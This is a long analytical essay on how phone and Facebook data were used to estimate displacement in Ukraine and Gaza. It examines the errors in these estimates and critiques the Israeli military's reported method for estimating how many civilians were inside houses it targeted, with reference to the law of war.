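Shibuya, Jones and Sekimoto (2024), in *Assessing internal displacement patterns in Ukraine*, used data from 139,761 people, about one in 300 of the population, between January and early April 2022. They recalculated each phone's home region every week and scaled the results to the 2020 population. The largest losses from Kyiv came in the second week of the invasion, and people were moving back from the third week onward. In the north, 19% of people from wealthier areas moved more than 500 kilometres, compared with 9% of people from poorer areas.

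They validated their results only by noting that the broad pattern, with people leaving the large cities and moving west, was consistent with two earlier studies of social media data, including Leasure and colleagues'. That consistency does little to confirm the size of any region's loss.

Part of the apparent movement may come from phones dropping out of the data. Shibuya and colleagues counted a phone as having moved out if its new home was in another region or an unknown place, including abroad. From the second week of January, before the invasion, they found more departures than arrivals in every region except Kyiv city. Moves within the country cannot produce this, because each departure from one region is an arrival in another. People must have been going abroad or phones dropping out, as they routinely do in app data.

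Iradukunda and colleagues adapted the Facebook method to their much larger set of app data. They estimated that more than 5 million people were displaced from their regions by April 2022, rising to about 10 million by late July and August. Counting moves between districts (raions), which includes shorter moves, they estimated a peak of over 17 million displaced people in mid-June.

Their region-level results correlated highly with IOM's surveys and the Facebook estimates. Their figures ran about 250,000 higher than Leasure and colleagues' throughout, which they attributed to the missing data from Luhansk and Donetsk. They wrote that power outages had caused the data to be missing, although Leasure and colleagues had only assumed this. Their figures were also well above IOM's in June and August, but came much closer when they excluded Crimea, which IOM's survey did not cover.

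These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The GPS estimates use the same formula and refugee counts as the Facebook estimates, so both would contain the same error if penetration changed unevenly. IOM's survey is more independent, but it counts people who moved within their region, so the most comparable figure is the district-level one, 17 million. This is more than twice the 7.1 million that IOM had found in late March. Some of the difference may be real growth in displacement, and some probably comes from ordinary moves and devices that stopped reporting.

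Estimates of how many people returned home can depend heavily on researchers' expectations. Iradukunda and colleagues tried two definitions of a return. The first required an absence of at least two weeks, and the number of returns fell from over 2 million to about 500,000 over the period. The second used an average absence of nine weeks, and the number rose to about 4 million in July. They chose the second because they considered a decline unrealistic, given visual and anecdotal evidence that people were going back to Kyiv and the north. They may have been right, but because they chose the definition to fit that expectation, the resulting increase is not evidence for it.

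Iradukunda and colleagues could not validate their district estimates, their most detailed results, because no comparable estimates existed. They noted that this is usual, because researchers produce such estimates where no others exist.

OPORA analysed data from the mobile operator Vodafone Ukraine and found that 8.3% of subscribers had moved to live elsewhere in the country since the invasion. It called this a lower bound because it could not tell where people with inactive SIM cards had gone, so the remaining 91.7% cannot be taken as the share who stayed.

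## Gaza: displacement estimates by researchers, statisticians and aid agencies

After the war began on 7 October 2023, power cuts and network damage affected all of Gaza, whereas in Ukraine outages and blocks distorted the counts for a few regions at a time. Researchers, the Palestinian statistics office, aid agencies and the Israeli military still published estimates. Several of these cover the flight from Gaza City between August and October 2025, so they can be compared.

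### Power and networks

Israel cut off Gaza's electricity soon after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October and barred fuel deliveries. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2023), the territory's only power plant ran out of fuel on 11 October. Airstrikes on 10 October destroyed two of the three main lines for mobile communication, and by the end of the month 15 of Gaza's 19 providers had shut down completely.

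Complete blackouts began on 27 October (about 34 hours), 1 November (more than 8 hours) and 5 November (more than 15 hours). Paltel, the main Palestinian telecommunications company, blamed Israel for all three, and Israeli officials declined to say whether they were responsible. On 29 October a generator failure after airstrikes cut service only in the north. A partial blackout is more misleading than a total one, because phones go offline in one area and keep working in others, just as they would if people had left.

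Paltel told Human Rights Watch that its teams had received one two-hour window to repair a major cable, eight days after it broke. The New Arab reported a sixth complete blackout in January 2024. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, says half of the network was destroyed and another quarter partly damaged, and cites a Paltel estimate that outages reached 80%. It also notes that Israeli restrictions limit Gaza's mobile networks to 2G, which is too slow for modern apps. People in Gaza may therefore be able to make calls when they cannot open Facebook, so operators' records and Facebook's counts can fail at different times.

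### Seven months of Facebook counts

Darin and colleagues estimated where Gaza's people were on each day from 7 October 2023 to 15 May 2024. They used a simpler version of the method used for Ukraine, dividing the surviving population among Gaza's five governorates in proportion to the number of Facebook users in each. They used one Facebook penetration rate for men and another for women, but applied the same two rates in every governorate because people were moving so fast that local rates would soon have been out of date.

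An estimated 499,000 adults left the two northern governorates between 14 October and 20 November. That was 61% of the adults in North Gaza and 73% of those in Gaza governorate, which includes Gaza City. The adult population of Rafah, in the far south, reached an estimated 979,000 on 7 February, six times its pre-war level. At the peak, about 750,000 people aged 20 and over were displaced, or 70% of that age group.

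Like the Ukrainian total, the 70% figure excludes people who moved within their own area and offsets departures with arrivals. It therefore doesn't conflict with the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *PCBS Highlights Data Collection Difficulties in Times of Crises* (2024), which used phone signals from early in the war to estimate that nine in ten people had been displaced at least once.

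Each daily count covered the previous 30 days, so a 34-hour blackout barely changed it, which is an advantage over the daily counts from Ukraine. But people who stay offline still drop out of the count once the 30 days have passed. If 10,000 users in a town lost their connection on 1 November and nobody moved, the count could stay near 10,000 all month and then fall to zero in early December. An analyst would then look for a cause in December and reach the wrong explanation.

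The window may also explain why the study missed people fleeing Rafah. Israel's invasion of the city began on 6 May, but Darin and colleagues could not detect people leaving any faster before their data ended nine days later. The study may have kept counting people in Rafah after they fled to places without a connection. This error would make a place look fuller than it is, which is less dangerous for anyone still there than making it look emptier.

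The 1,000-user floor is dangerous because it can make an inhabited area look empty. The team collected figures for men and women separately, so an area could hold nearly 2,000 users without showing any. If each user represented two adults, and there was one child for every adult, that would be almost 8,000 people. The floor matters little for a governorate with 200,000 adults, but it makes the data useless for deciding whether a small town or neighbourhood is empty.

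### Six places for five governorates

Facebook's tool gave figures for only six places in Gaza, and their boundaries were not published. Beit Lahia and Beit Hanoun together represented North Gaza, which also includes Jabalia and its refugee camp. Gaza City, Bureij, Khan Younis and Rafah each represented one of the other four governorates.

The study's numbers suggest the fit was poor. If 412,000 adults were 73% of those in Gaza governorate, the governorate had about 564,000 adults before the war. But the statistics bureau put its whole population at 754,000, and about half of Gaza's people are under 18, so it probably had nearer 380,000 adults. The same calculation for North Gaza gives 143,000 adults, when about 220,000 would be expected. Facebook may have counted users from Jabalia as being in Gaza City, or people in the city may have used Facebook more. Such an error would affect the figures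 before and after the flight alike, so the percentages could still be accurate, but the numbers of people are unreliable.

Uneven network damage is a bigger problem. Darin and colleagues tested it in an appendix and found that the correction to the overall population spreads the error across all governorates, which reduces it in the damaged one. The reduction is small where few people remain. If 100,000 adults are still in the north and 1,050,000 are in the south, and half of the northern users lose their connection, the corrected estimate for the north is about 52,000, which recovers only about 2,000 of the 50,000 missing adults.

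The figure for Rafah may contain the same error. If 979,000 adults were there on 7 February, only about 170,000 were in the other four governorates combined. Rafah was the last large refuge, so much of this concentration is surely real, but if phones worked better there than elsewhere, the estimate would include people who were somewhere else.

An apparent return to the north in November is also doubtful. The estimates for the two northern governorates rose by up to 107,000 adults around the truce of 24 to 30 November, starting three days before it. Darin and colleagues inferred that people had anticipated the agreement. Some may have, but phones coming back online in the north would produce the same rise without anyone moving.

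### What the Facebook estimates were checked against

Darin and colleagues mainly checked the Facebook estimates against reports from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which published estimates of all displaced people and counts of those in its shelters. The Facebook estimates followed the shelter counts at first, but from December they moved towards UNRWA's estimates of all displaced people. Darin and colleagues attribute this to the shelters overflowing. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the comparison switched from one UNRWA series to another partway through. The UNRWA figures also cover the whole Strip, so they cannot be used to check how many people remained in any one governorate.

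The team also ran the method on Egypt and Jordan, where it never showed more than 3% of people away from their home region. So the method does not produce large false movements where networks work normally. But in Ukraine it showed 1,595,000 people displaced on a single day, 20 April 2022 (the paper misprints the year as 2024), about eight weeks into the invasion. The paper names no event that could have moved so many at once, and a fault in Meta's counts may explain the figure. Ukraine's peak of 22% displaced, which the paper compares with Gaza's 70%, falls on the same day.

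A much more serious disagreement concerns the north in November 2023. In *807 thousand Palestinians still reside in Gaza and North Gaza Governorates* (2023), the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics estimated that two-thirds of the north's 1.2 million people were still there on the evening of 11 November. It used data from telecommunications companies, population projections, and household surveys from earlier that year, including one on phones and internet use.

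Nine days later, the Facebook estimates put only about 208,000 adults in the north, or roughly 400,000 people including children. For both figures to be right, about 400,000 people would have had to leave in nine days, as many as the bureau thought had left in the previous five weeks. Many people did leave in November, but part of the gap probably comes from Facebook users in the north losing their connection. The operators' data could have the same weakness, and the bureau did not publish its calculation. dpa's *Palestinian Authority*, a news agency report from that week, noted that nobody could independently verify the bureau's figure.

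By October 2024 the bureau had become more cautious. It wrote that people were moving so often that it was now difficult to rely on phone signals to estimate how many were displaced.

### Gaza City, August to October 2025

After a ceasefire in January 2025, many displaced families went back north, and the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics estimated that more than a million people were living there. Israel began a new offensive against Gaza City in August and ordered the whole city to leave on 9 September. The bureau's *740 Thousand Palestinians reside in the North of Gaza Strip* (2025) put the population of the north at 740,000 on 16 September. The bureau relied particularly on data from the mobile operators, despite its own warning a year earlier, and did not explain what had changed. Counting the people in an area may be easier than working out who is displaced, since an analyst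 doesn't need to know where each person used to live.

The same count two days later might have found almost no phones in an area with around 700,000 people. On 17 September, strikes hit Paltel's infrastructure and cut off northern Gaza's internet, for 48 hours according to RSF's *Journalists recount how Israeli strikes deprived Northern Gaza of information*. On 18 September, al-Mughrabi (2025) reported in *Gaza hit by telecoms blackout as Israeli tanks advance* that phone and internet lines were down across the Strip.

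Aid agencies counted people on the roads instead. The Site Management Cluster, the group of agencies that coordinates work in displacement sites, recorded 418,699 movements from north to south between 14 August and 4 October in its *Population Movement Monitoring Flash Update 32* (2025). Observers stood at four points in central and southern Gaza from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. They missed anyone who travelled at night or stopped before reaching them, and counted anyone who made the journey twice as two movements. The cluster thought the real number was probably higher because many people were moving at night, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #326* (2025).

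Repeat journeys probably matter less. Vine (2025), in a study for Brown University, calculated about 3.7 displacements per displaced person in Gaza over two years of war. Few people could have fled from north to south several times in seven weeks, so dividing the cluster's total by 3.7 would be wrong.

The Israeli military's estimates of how many people had left Gaza City rose from 70,000 to 250,000, then 400,000 and, by about 21 September, 550,000, The Jerusalem Post reported. FDD's Long War Journal's *More than 600,000 Gazans have evacuated Gaza City amid growing IDF offensive* (2025) gave 640,000 for 23 September. In early October the military said that 900,000 had left and 100,000 to 200,000 remained, but The Jerusalem Post (2025) added that the military had no precise method for counting. Gaza's civil defence agency, which operates under Hamas authority, put the number who had left below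 70,000 when the military's total was 250,000, according to Nova News' *Israeli military reports 250,000 evacuated from Gaza City amid intensified operations*.

Satellite images provided a check that did not depend on phones or either side's statements. *Analysis of Makeshift Sites Population Movement During the Gaza City Offensive* (2025) compared images from 22 August, 15 September and 5 October. Analysts outlined every cluster of at least five tents, estimated how much of it the shelters covered, divided that area by the size of an average shelter, and multiplied the result by the median number of occupants per shelter. By 5 October the population of tent sites in Gaza City and North Gaza had fallen by about 136,000, or 95%, while in the south it had risen by about 159,000.

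| Date (2025) | Source | Area | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics | Northern Gaza | Mainly operators' phone data | 740,000 still there |
| About 17 September | Israeli military | Gaza City | Not explained | 400,000 had left |
| 23 September | OCHA, from the cluster's data | North to south | Observers on roads, daytime | 388,400 movements since 14 August |
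| 23 September | Israeli military, in FDD's Long War Journal | Gaza City | Not explained | 640,000 had left |
| 4 October | Site Management Cluster | North to south | Observers on roads, daytime | 418,699 movements since 14 August |
| 5 October | *Analysis of Makeshift Sites Population Movement During the Gaza City Offensive* | Tent sites in the north | Satellite images | 136,000 fewer people since 22 August |
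| About 5 October | Israeli military, in The Jerusalem Post | Gaza City | No precise method | 900,000 had left; 100,000 to 200,000 remained |

### Which differences have an explanation

The bureau's and the military's figures for mid-September may be compatible. If 740,000 people were still in the north and 400,000 had left, the starting population was 1.14 million. The bureau had estimated "over one million" for an area larger than Gaza City. The gap between these totals is smaller than the uncertainty about how many people were there in August.

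That uncertainty matters much more as an area empties. If 900,000 people left a city of 1 million, 100,000 remained, but if the city had 1.14 million people, 240,000 remained. A 14% larger starting population means more than twice as many people are still in the city.

Tent counts are lower than the other estimates because most people were not in tent sites. A fall of 136,000 people, or 95%, implies that about 7,000 were left in northern tent sites in early October. That week, however, the cluster knew of more than 31,000 people in 49 informal settlements and collective centres in Gaza City alone, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #329* (2025). Collective centres are buildings, such as schools, so a tent count misses the people inside. The method also leaves out scattered tents and uses a fixed number of people per shelter, even when newcomers crowd into existing ones.

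The images do support the other sources on direction. Alcini and Skinner (2025) found in *Satellite images show mass evacuation from northern Gaza amid Israeli ground offensive* that large camps in the city almost vanished between 4 and 15 September. The statistics bureau's statement repeats this finding and cites their article, so its description of the tents is not independent evidence.

The gap between the military's totals and the road counts is harder to explain. Up to 23 September, the observers had recorded about six movements for every ten people the military said had left, a difference that night travel could explain. Over the next 11 or 12 days, the military's total rose by 260,000 and the observers' by about 30,000, or little more than one movement for every nine people. Either the observers began missing far more people than before, or the military raised its estimate for reasons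 other than new departures. The cluster said restrictions on access were affecting its data, but neither it nor the military published enough to show which explanation is right.

Movements after the ceasefire of 10 October suggest that the road counts were too low. The Site Management Cluster's *Population Movement Monitoring Monthly Update* (2025) for October recorded 524,536 journeys back north in three weeks, over 100,000 more than the Cluster had recorded going south. Some were short trips to inspect a house or fetch belongings, and some people going north had fled before August. But it recorded more than 176,800 journeys on 10 October alone, and few of those can have been repeat trips.

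OCHA wrote in early October that "a couple of hundred thousand people" were believed to remain in the north. This is close to the military's estimate, but OCHA did not explain where its figure came from. Subtracting the cluster's 418,699 movements from a million leaves about 580,000, so OCHA must have used something else. If it used the military's total, the agreement does not corroborate that total. The military's figure is also close to what it had expected before most people left. Al Bawaba's *Israeli army* (2025) reported on 4 September that the army expected about 200,000 people to refuse to leave.

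Many of those who stayed had no real choice. The cluster's informants put the cost of transport south at between $2,723 and $3,631, and the World Food Programme reported that those left in Gaza City either could not afford the journey or were too vulnerable to make it. Some had disabling injuries. In Ukraine, too, those who stayed were older and poorer than those who left, and older and poorer people are less likely to have a working phone. A phone-based estimate would therefore probably have been least accurate for the last people in the city, even with a working network.

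News reports added a further error. On 20 September, Heuer (2025), in *Gaza City mostly empty amid Israeli offensive against Hamas*, reported the military's statement that more than half of about a million residents had begun to leave. The day before, the military had told AFP (2025) that about 480,000 had left. By the military's estimate, roughly half a million people were still in the city when the headline described it as mostly empty.

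## Gaza: the Israeli military's evacuation map

In 2025 the Israeli military announced running totals of how many people had left Gaza City but did not explain how it had counted them. It had been more open at the start of the war, in October 2023, when it let reporters watch a live map, built from phone data, of how many people remained in each part of Gaza. Later investigations, which rely largely on anonymous soldiers and officials, reported that before bombing a house, the military estimated how many people were inside by applying the figure for the whole neighbourhood. Better phone data would not remove the error this introduces.

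### What reporters saw

The New York Times published the first account of the map on 16 October 2023, three days after the military had ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. Human Rights Watch, drawing on that article and on later ones in The Washington Post and the Guardian, describes an office at the military's southern headquarters in Beersheba where large screens showed Gaza divided into 620 blocks. Each block was coloured by how many of its residents had left, and labels marked hospitals, mosques and shelters. The system tracked more than a million phones using cell tower triangulation and other surveillance data. Officers told the reporters that they used the map to help decide what the military could do in a place and which types of weapons to use.

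Gaza's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so the military was apparently tracking nearly all of them. Each phone represented about two people, since more than two million people lived in Gaza.

Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023), a summary of the New York Times article, explains that a neighbourhood was white or red on the map while most residents were still there and turned yellow and green as they left. A general said that a brigade commander could use the colours to judge how many civilians remained and decide whether to send in tanks and infantry. The newspaper took the demonstration as an attempt to show that the military was working to reduce harm to civilians.

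Seven weeks later, on 4 December, the military invited reporters again. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a control room with drone footage on three screens, where analysts, lawyers and translators worked around an officer with phone numbers for tens of thousands of civilians. They used the map, by then divided into 623 zones, to tell people where to go next by call, text and leaflet. Green zones had lost up to 75% of their residents. Blue zones, all in the south, held up to three times their normal population, so the system could register arrivals as well as departures. An Israeli official argued that the evacuation orders, though traumatic, had saved lives.

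That same evening a near-total communications blackout hit Gaza, and service only partly returned the next day. If the map had relied on phone data alone and nobody had adjusted it, the crowded blue zones would have seemed to empty overnight. The staff would surely have noticed, just as Leasure and colleagues noticed when the figures for two Ukrainian regions dropped to zero. They would have had more trouble spotting an outage that covered a few blocks.

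Losing phone or internet service also cuts people off from warnings. Alaa Rajab, who had fled Gaza City for Khan Younis with his wife and three children, had no internet and only intermittent phone service. He told the Post he had recently received no calls or leaflets about where to go. A family in that position may stay because no warning reaches it, and without service it is also left out of the count of people who stayed.

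### Population figures in a website's code

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what may be some of the data behind the map. The military had left it, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation information website. For each of the 620 blocks, the code contained population figures, information on civilian movements and Israeli troop presence, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop data matched the front lines of mid-November 2023.

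Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them, though they resembled what reporters had described. It also thought the data might be used to project civilian harm from attacks. It sent the military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the military's method, points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after the census. Uncorrected census figures would therefore leave out these children and still include people who had since died or moved away.

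Outdated population figures have little effect on a block's colour, because population cancels out when calculating the share of residents remaining. They do cause errors when someone converts that share back into a number of people. If the census shows seven people in a house that now has ten, a share of 20% gives 1.4 people instead of two. The website's code held totals for blocks, not houses, and it is not publicly known which figures the military used for houses.

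### From a block to a house

A population estimate for a whole block might help a general decide whether to send in tanks, but an officer planning to bomb a house needs to know how many people are inside it. Two newspaper investigations in December 2024 reported that the military had often used phone data to estimate this number as well.

The New York Times found that the military "often relied on a crude statistical model", as Mackenzie summarised it for Reuters, and that the model used mainly estimates of phone use, not extensive surveillance of a building. According to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024), the military had used detailed surveillance in earlier campaigns. The switch came with an increase in bombing. The military used about 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the following eight months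 combined.

Dwoskin (2024) reported the formula for estimating occupancy in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation. An intelligence officer, speaking anonymously, described an order to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, used the count to estimate how many people were in the district, and divided that by the number who normally lived there. If a building's occupancy was estimated at 25% or less, the software showed green, and the case could go to a commander, who decided whether to bomb.

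Just Security gives the remaining step, which applies the area's rate to each building:

people in the house = people who lived there before the war × share of the area's residents still present

If the military judged that half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, it would assume that a house with ten residents now held five. It estimates the share who remain by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, so this figure is the same as the apparent remaining share. If half the people stay and half of their phones stop working, the calculation gives 25%, and the building turns green on the map.

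The officer told the Post that the analysis was stunningly simple. It made no allowance for phones that were off or out of power, or for children without phones. Two other people told the paper that the military's software also analysed drone footage when counting the civilians in an area, so the method may have varied between units or over time.

The estimate mattered because the military set limits on how many civilians it could put at risk. The New York Times reported a limit of 20 for each low-ranking fighter, and Mackenzie notes that the military halved the limit for such targets from November 2023. If 60 people lived in a building before the war and the military estimated that the area was 25% full, it would count 15 people in the building. That is under the limit of 20, even if all 60 were inside.

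The military told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used methods "that adhere to the rules of law", according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. It also blamed Hamas for operating among civilians. It told The Washington Post that its data tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". The military did not address the calculation for houses in either statement.

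### Green areas with people in them

+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported in June that the military was still using the method. It relies on two anonymous intelligence sources, who said that in May they had noticed the military bombing homes and killing families while recording the homes as empty or nearly empty.

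One source said that green in the evacuation tables meant that between 0 and 20% of the population remained. The whole area of Khan Younis where this source was working was green, "and it clearly wasn't". The software reduced the number of people in each house by the area's estimated evacuation rate, so a house with ten residents before the war appeared to hold two. Staff often did not examine the house itself.

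Two sources cannot show how common such errors were across Gaza, but their description closely matches the one in The Washington Post six months earlier. They also went further than the earlier reports, saying the military knew many of these houses were full.

The best-known case from that period is a strike in late May 2025 that hit the Khan Younis home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband, Hamdi, also a doctor, died of his wounds a few days later. The military said that it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. Under the reported rule, a family of twelve in a green area would appear as two or three people. But the military has not published its estimate for that house, so the case shows only that it publicly described a city as evacuated while a large family was living there.

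In the other case, +972 Magazine reported that a strike on a school, one of at least six hit since early May, had killed three times as many civilians as the military had estimated were there. If so, the estimate missed at least two-thirds of the civilians in the school, and more if any survived. The article does not name the school or give the numbers, so nobody else can check them, and it does not explain how the military made the estimate. The rule for houses would not work for a school, since nobody lived there before the war.

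+972 Magazine had asked the military for comment and had received no reply when it published.

The reports also differ on what green meant.

| When | Source | Meaning of green |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Newser, from The New York Times | Most residents had left |
| December 2023 | The Washington Post | Up to 75% of residents had left |
| Published December 2024 | The Washington Post | A building was at most 25% occupied |
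| May 2025 | +972 Magazine | Between 0 and 20% of residents remained |

Taken literally, the December 2023 description means that at least a quarter of the residents remained in every green zone, while the one published a year later means that at most a quarter did. None of the definitions requires an area to be empty. With more than two million people in 620 blocks, the average block had over 3,200 residents, so about 650 people would still be there if 20% remained.

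### Why the average fails for a house

Suppose the military's figure for an area is exactly right. The area has 100 houses, and ten people lived in each before the war. Twenty families have stayed and eighty have left, so 200 of the 1,000 residents, or 20%, remain. The calculation assigns two people to every house, but eighty houses are empty and twenty hold ten people each.

The military bombs a house because it believes that a particular person is there, and a house with one member of a family in it is likely to contain the others. These errors therefore don't cancel out over many strikes, as they would if the military chose houses at random. In that case, one strike in five would hit a full house, and the average number of people inside would be two, as recorded.

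*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cites six anonymous intelligence officers who said that the Israeli military regularly attacked suspected fighters at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the suspects so that the military could strike once they had entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this.

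If the tracking were perfect, every strike would hit a full house, and twenty strikes would endanger 200 people, including the targets, compared with a recorded total of 40. Tracking is not perfect. If it correctly flagged nine in ten of the full houses and wrongly flagged one in ten of the empty ones, it would flag 18 full houses and 8 empty ones. About 69% of the flagged houses would be full, and the flagged houses would hold 6.9 people on average, more than three times the recorded figure of two per house.

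The estimate for an occupied house becomes less accurate as an area empties and appears safer to bomb. If whole families leave or stay together and the military strikes only occupied houses, the true number of people inside is the estimate divided by the share of residents still in the area. The estimate is too low by a factor of two when half the residents remain, five when 20% remain, and twenty when 5% remain.

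The size of the error depends on whether families move together. If each of the ten people decided separately whether to leave, a house with the target at home would hold an average of 2.8 people (the target and 1.8 of the other nine) instead of the recorded two, a much smaller error. But families in Gaza often did move together. Muhammad al-Natour, whom The Washington Post interviewed in December 2023, had just moved his mother and 24 other relatives from Khan Younis to Rafah. Reasons for staying, such as having no money for transport or a relative who cannot travel, can also apply to a whole household.

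People who stay may also gather in fewer buildings, as Just Security notes. If the 200 people in the example crowd into ten houses, each holds 20 people, but the calculation still gives two for each. In an area that has lost residents, the method can never estimate more people in a house than lived there before the war.

Phone errors make the problem worse. In the earlier example, a district that was 40% full looked 10.5% full, so a house that normally holds ten people would appear to hold about one. If each family had either stayed or left as a whole, every occupied house would still hold ten.

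### What an army can see

The Israeli military has much better data than any aid agency, and some of the errors described earlier don't apply to it. Flowminder had data on one operator's customers in Haiti, and Darin and colleagues had Facebook's totals for six places in Gaza. A system that follows over a million phones in a territory with about that many subscriptions misses few customers of any operator. If it also records the exchanges between idle phones and the network, it includes people who seldom call. Comparing Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels may detect some phones that have no mobile signal.

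The military can also follow individual phones. If a phone disappears from a block in Gaza City and reappears in Rafah, its owner has probably left. If it doesn't reappear anywhere, the phone data don't show whether its owner has left. An analyst could put these phones in a separate category, as Idzalika and colleagues did in the Philippines, and report a range for the number of people still present. The published accounts all describe a single percentage, and none mentions such a category.

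More complete records can't show people whose phones have no power or who never had a phone, and they don't prevent errors caused by network failures. Gaza is about 25 miles long and 3.7 to 7.5 miles wide, so the 620 blocks cover an average of roughly 0.6 square kilometres each. When a tower fails and its traffic moves to another, a block that small can easily appear to lose people to its neighbour.

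Hundreds of phones connecting from a block are good evidence that civilians are there, and a commander who holds fire in the map's red blocks for that reason will save lives. A low count is much weaker evidence that civilians have left. The map can therefore be good enough for deciding where to send more warnings but bad for deciding that a house holds only two people.

RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis from a British defence research institute, describes an extraordinarily dense surveillance network and maintains that the Israeli military makes every decision to strike with "near-comprehensive knowledge" of the location and the expected casualties. That conflicts with the anonymous accounts, in which officers relied on a percentage for the neighbourhood. Both could be partly right if the military could look closely at any house but often did not.

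Just Security estimates that the military could observe any building in Gaza within minutes. It expects the military to argue that in the early weeks it had no chance to collect better information and that a rough estimate was better than none. That argument has some force when fighters are firing from a building, but less when the target is asleep at home.

The pace of the bombing helps to explain why officers used a shortcut. The military said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or almost 430 a day (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). Watching each target for an hour beforehand would have occupied about 18 drones around the clock. Just Security writes that dozens of drones were watching Gaza's cities, though they had other work as well. A drone can't see through a roof, but it can show people going in and out. Officers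 could also have phoned the residents, which the officer who spoke to The Washington Post thought would have been slower but more accurate.

Just Security also cites a Second World War case in which statistics were more accurate than conventional intelligence. Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month, while intelligence reports put the figure at 1,400. German records later showed 245. The method worked because a tank's serial number had little to do with whether the Allies captured it. In Gaza, however, the power cuts and bombing that drive people out also cut off the phones of those who stay, and the military picks houses because it thinks someone is inside. The mathematicians also needed only a national total, for which an average is enough, not the occupancy of a particular house.

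### Who checks the number

The reported calculation of the number of civilians in a house is a division followed by a multiplication, though news coverage often treats the estimate as part of the military's artificial intelligence. An officer could do the calculation on paper, and one who knew where the figure came from could also work out why it fails. Human Rights Watch describes two of the military's tools as machine learning: Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack.

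A person makes the final decision. Human Rights Watch notes that people decide on and carry out attacks separately from the tools. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must approve every recommendation, and RUSI writes that military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day.

The published details of these checks mostly concern the target's identity. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, to make sure the target was male. The Washington Post reported that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. Neither account describes a routine check on how many other people were in the house. According to Just Security, the military extremely rarely used other intelligence to establish this number at the time of a strike.

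Without such a check, a commander who sees "two civilians" can weigh that number carefully and still be badly wrong. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets by the thousand within seconds, human approval of each one is little evidence of who is being killed. Slower approvals would not solve the problem if officers had no better figure.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA* opened in Venice. Its title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that anonymous officers in the film allege the military built civilian casualties into its targeting decisions. In their account, *‘NAZA’*, the directors Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional.

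Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes part of the process for the whole, because estimates of collateral damage were inputs to decisions, not the decisions themselves. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and writes that the military designed the system to minimise casualties. Doubts about the witnesses affect how much we know about how often officers relied on the calculation, but they don't affect the arithmetic. A system designed to limit casualties cannot do so reliably if its estimate of the number of people inside is a fifth of the true number.

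The military could settle much of this by comparing its estimates with the number of people its strikes killed. Sources told +972 Magazine that it did not count civilian deaths after strikes. Just Security reports that the military rarely tried to count them, although American officers and some of the military's own staff had warned that the method was inaccurate. In January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 deaths in Gaza, according to Ben Daniel. But that total includes fighters and people who died in other kinds of attack, so it can't be used to test the estimates for houses.

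A small sample would be enough. In the example of 100 houses, twenty strikes on randomly chosen houses would hit about four full ones, while twenty strikes on houses that the tracking had flagged would hit about fourteen. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Investigators would need only the recorded estimate for each of the twenty houses and a count of the people who were inside.

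## What the law of war requires of such estimates

An army that misjudges how many people are in a house has not necessarily broken the law. Under the law of war, an attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, not on how many people it killed. A population estimate matters legally because it shapes that expectation.

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has 174 parties. An estimate that few people remain in an area matters more for some of the treaty's rules than for others.

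| Rule | What the attacker must do | What a low estimate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 52) | Attack only military objectives | Nothing |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated | More attacks seem acceptable |
| Choice of weapons and methods (Article 57) | Take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm | A large bomb seems as safe as a small one |
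| Choice of target (Article 57) | Pick the least dangerous of several equally useful targets | The attack may go to the area with the most dead phones |
| Warning (Article 57) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | No warning seems necessary |

The principle of distinction applies whatever the population estimate, because an empty house is still a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Article 51 also forbids bombarding separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single target. This ban protects concentrations of civilian buildings as well as people, so it still applies after the residents leave.

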